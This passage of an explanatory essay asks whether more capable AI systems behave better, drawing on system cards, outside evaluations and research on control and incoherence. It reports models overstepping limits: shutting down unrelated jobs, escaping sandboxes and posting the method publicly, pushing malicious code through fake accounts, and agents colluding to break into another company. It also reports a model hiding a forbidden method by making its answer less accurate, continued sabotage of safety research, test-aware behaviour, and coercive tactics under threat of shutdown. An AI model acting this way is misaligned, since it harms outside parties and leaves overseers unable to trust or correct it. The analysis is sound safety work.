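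Most people will take this as evidence that the theory is wrong, and they may be right. The same problem arises without hedonium, though. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to continue in our present form. Humans kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, so a machine that counted animal suffering equally might at least use force to stop us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion and note that extinction needn't involve harming anyone.

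Another problem is that a good agent sometimes disobeys. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a tension between encouraging AI systems to act like virtuous agents and discouraging attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful system. "Existential risk" here refers to dispositions that would increase an AI's independence and its potential to control people. Training a system to stay subordinate reduces these dispositions, but a system that obeys against its own considered judgement is more likely to help people with bad intentions.

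Gawdat expects an AI to disobey an order to wipe out most of humanity, and nearly everyone would want it to. But an AI that disobeys whenever it judges an order wrong might also refuse to let people correct it or switch it off. If it were much more intelligent than they were, people might have no way of telling whether it had seen a moral truth they had missed or had made a mistake.

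## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, the best-aligned it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Alignment is how far a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. In the same system card, its published report on how it tested the model, the company also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Mythos Preview was far more capable than earlier Claude models, especially at finding and exploiting flaws in software. If greater intelligence makes a system safer, Anthropic's judgement that the risk had gone up needs explaining.

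### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in greater danger because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places. The earlier calculation of expected harm follows the same pattern.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same can happen with AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts wrongly. It often uses methods that ordinary users can't easily follow, so they are less likely to notice a problem. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and supervise it less, as the company's own staff did with Mythos Preview.

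The model rarely behaved badly in testing. One test put it partway through a difficult task, under time pressure and with nobody to ask, where it could finish the job by taking a destructive shortcut. It took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time, a significant improvement on every earlier model. In a broader set of tests, behaviour related to deception was less than half as common as in its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

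Even so, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its staff's use of the model, nearly all of them involving earlier versions. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job across the company, despite warnings to be careful. A tester asked another to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and send a researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Very rarely, early versions hid what they had done. One found the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate.

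Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It treats risk as the product of how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model attempts serious sabotage in 1% of its opportunities and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, while a newer model attempts it in only 0.1% but succeeds half the time. The newer model behaves better, but the chance of successful sabotage per opportunity rises from 0.01% to 0.05%.

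Redwood Research, an American non-profit, built a research programme on this distinction. In a 2024 essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that developers should make sure their safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to get round them. This is fairly easy with a weak model, which lacks the ability to get past them. As models become more capable, they get better at finding gaps in the safeguards, and they become useful enough for companies to give them important work and the access it requires. Greenblatt and Shlegeris didn't expect the approach to work for systems vastly more capable than humans.

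A model that never attempts sabotage does no harm through sabotage, however capable it is, but developers would have to know that the rate of attempts was zero or close enough to it. Rare harms are easy to miss in a short trial, and if a very capable model handles millions of tasks a day, even one attempt in a million could matter a great deal.

### An uneven record

Anthropic's next models didn't show the improvement in behaviour with each gain in capability that we would expect if intelligence reliably improved conduct. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 and was the most capable model the company had trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models.

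Outside tests made Mythos 5 look worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026).

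Later models did much better on one similar measure. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the security news site Help Net Security.

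Lower capability doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 behaved better. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks whose results people can check. Mythos 5.2 also found 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that others had already discovered, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Yet Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 left the sandbox at almost the same rate. Across these three models, capability was a poor guide to how often a model broke out.

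OpenAI's record also includes a step backwards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

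Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June 2026, best fits the comparison with mountain guides, in which the novice is clumsier but isn't asked to lead the most dangerous climbs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 found that it was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Yet it rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, one step below the low rating for the better-behaved Mythos 5.

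These ratings are Anthropic's judgements of its own products. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic explained in the Mythos 5.1 system card that its rating reflected increased uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low but complains that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes".

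### When a model suspects a test

A falling rate of misconduct in tests is good news only if models behave the same way outside them. Just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Researchers can look for such suspicion in a model's internal activity as well as in what it writes. Using this method, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. For later models, the company used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In a separate test by AISI, published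 in December 2026, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

A model that breaks out of the sandbox in 3.1% of test cases could be nearly as good as it looks or far worse, depending on how often it suspects a test. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one, so every breach comes from the cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 43% of cases, its breakout rate in the rest is 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the rate is 3.1 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. Neither figure is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the percentages come from different tests and a model can suspect a test without behaving any differently.

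Suspecting that it is being tested might also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the real computer systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set it up wrongly and they were connected. To the extent that the models believed what they were told, a follower of Socrates could cite these cases as evidence that wrongdoing comes from ignorance, since the harm came from a false belief and knowing the truth might have prevented it. More intelligence would have helped only by making the models better at noticing that the systems were real.

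cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness of tests makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out is to suppress the internal patterns linked to suspicion and run the tests again. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours on a set of checks that included a version of this experiment. The checks turned up no sign of a consistent hidden goal. They also missed the most worrying conduct, which appeared only later, when people used the model for long, real tasks.

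The same doubt applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

### Mistakes or wrong aims?

When an AI system does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or behaving erratically. The distinction matters for the view that limited intelligence causes wrongdoing. On that view, we would expect a machine without ego, fear or greed to make mistakes, but fewer as it became more capable.

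Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0%, the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and at 100%, its errors have no consistent direction.

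Suppose four invented systems are supposed to keep a greenhouse at 20°C.

| System | Temperature it sets | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 23° | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17° or 23°, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 20° or 26°, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
| D | 19° or 23°, equally often | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

System A acts as if its goal were a warmer greenhouse, while System B seems to have the right goal but fails to reach it. Their total error is the same. System D has less than a third of System C's error, but scatter makes up a larger share of System D's error than of System C's.

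Hägele and colleagues applied this method to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. All of these are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

Their firmest finding is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held when a model attempted the same question repeatedly. The longer half of its attempts was less consistent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, its answer changed nearly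 every time.

Size had mixed effects on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the in the latter case the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small and large models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer, but their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (inconsistent error). They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably.

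Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, as people usually imagine a superintelligence doing. Their conclusion only partly supports the limited-intelligence account, because their larger models were still erratic on hard problems.

Critics on the online forum LessWrong objected that the paper overemphasized the cases in which larger models were less coherent, when in most of its comparisons they were more coherent. Hägele and colleagues call the effect of size "experiment dependent". A related problem is that error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from scatter, so it can rise even when the total error falls. In the greenhouse example, it rises from 50% to 80% between System C and System D, although the scatter falls from 9 to 4.

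Wrong answers in a science quiz are also very different from misconduct. A burglar who tries the windows one night and the back door the next is unpredictable in his methods, but his goal is still to steal the silver. To call a model's conduct incoherent in a way that matters for safety, researchers would need to measure its goals, which is much harder than marking multiple-choice answers.

The most serious limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers, so the training goal and the intended goal were nearly the same. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn to pursue it more accurately. Its errors will scatter less, but the consistent error from the faulty reward will remain.

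### Breaking a rule to finish the job

The incidents with Mythos Preview don't fit either of these pictures very well. In nearly every case, the model was trying to finish a task someone had given it, by means the person wouldn't have approved. It wasn't acting at random, and Anthropic is fairly confident that it wasn't pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

The model also sometimes knew the rule. When Anthropic's researchers examined its internal activity during such episodes, they often found patterns linked to rule-breaking, security risk and concealment, even when its written reasoning mentioned none of these. The system card for Mythos 5 similarly concludes that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. A pattern linked to rule-breaking may show only that the model has recognised what the situation is about. But if Anthropic's reading is right,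 the model knew the rule and ranked finishing the job above it. It then looks more like Kant's second accountant, who also ranks something else above a rule he knows, than like Socrates' man, who misjudges the size of a pleasure.

A better reasoner won't necessarily change that ranking, and two outside tests suggest that such a system may act on the ranking more forcefully. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run vending machines in competition with two older Claude models. Each model was instructed to maximise its profits relative to the others and warned that all but the most profitable would be shut down. The Mythos model was substantially more aggressive than the older ones. It turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's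 prices. The model didn't need greed or fear of its own to act this way, because the instructions gave it a profit goal and a threat of shutdown in their place.

In the other test, outside evaluators gave models a record in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and let them continue from there. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions didn't match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% and 8% for the older models. So in this test the more capable model behaved worse, and its written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its actions. Anthropic calls this a narrow weakness and may be right, since none of the models began any sabotage unprompted.

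### What moved the agents?

A much larger incident offers some evidence about motives. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

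METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' conduct and reasoning that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

This is a mild motive for a break-in, and many students would recognise it. It is closer to an instrumental goal than to hatred, because knowing how the examiner awards marks helps with almost anything an agent might want from an exam. It counts as greed or ego only if those words cover any wish to do well. A weaker model could have wanted the same information, but it couldn't have found the flaw that let the others out. In this case, greater capability seems to have turned an ordinary wish into an attack on another company.

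METR's conclusion depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, and the tests of Mythos Preview suggest that such reasoning doesn't always fully show what drives a model. We also can't tell from the reported motive why so many agents joined in. Each might have decided to join independently, or some might have joined because others already had.

An experiment published in November 2026 makes group influence more plausible. *Aligning AI Teams*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, used software and consulting tasks to investigate why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. It traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams checked things less often and were more likely to ignore problems they found or pass them on.

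Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for everyone. Having the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other's contributions didn't reliably help. The agents behaved better when they knew whose job safety was, without needing more intelligence or a different character. The officials at Wannsee worked in an organisation that had the opposite effect, because each could see himself as one link in a chain. The comparison is limited, since those officials wanted the outcome and the agents only neglected to prevent one. Still, it is hard to blame limited intelligence for a fault that appears when an agent joins a team and shrinks when one agent is named safety lead.

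### Capability or training?

Anthropic credits the improvement in Mythos Preview both to changes in training and to "the more powerful model's increased capacity for discernment". The role of discernment is the best support these systems offer for the limited-intelligence account. Some misconduct is a failure to see what one is doing, and more capable models should do less of it. For example, a model that understands a computer system better is more likely to notice that a command will delete a colleague's work, and one that understands people better is more likely to see through a harmless-sounding request for help with a crime.

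To find out how much of the improvement comes from discernment, we would need to vary discernment and training separately. The closest we have to a test of training alone is a comparison of earlier and later versions of the same model. All of the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. Anthropic saw no comparable misbehaviour or attempts at deception in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The versions may have differed slightly in ability, but probably not enough to explain the improvement. Comparisons between models also suggest that something besides ability matters. Opus 4.8 matched the more capable Mythos Preview in alignment, and the still more capable Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

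Training can also make a model behave worse, and Anthropic's risk update lists several ways this happens. If a model can pass a programming test in training by writing code that merely produces the expected answers, it may learn to do the same for paying customers. When training rewards a small fault, the model can develop different and more dangerous ones. Other faults come from the text a model reads before this training, which Anthropic believes is the root cause of the blackmail in its earlier tests. Training that rewards long-term planning could in theory teach a model to seek power, even if every reward was for something harmless. Anthropic searched its training tasks for any that might encourage power-seeking and found nothing concerning, but it concedes that its checks had missed other faulty tasks.

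To isolate the effect of capability, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same material with the same rewards, then expose them all to the same temptations. The comparison of Qwen3 models comes close to such a test for wrong answers, but not for misconduct. Commercial developers usually improve a model's abilities and revise its training at the same time, so we can't tell which change was responsible for a better result from Mythos 5.2 or a worse one from GPT-6.1 Astra.

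Even a clean test might not separate the two completely, because what a model learns from training depends on what it can already do. While Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model tried to get round the limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. When it succeeded, it could download data that made the task easier, and any reward it then received would have reinforced this behaviour. A weaker model in the same training would have failed to get round the limits, so it could not have learned that doing so led to reward.
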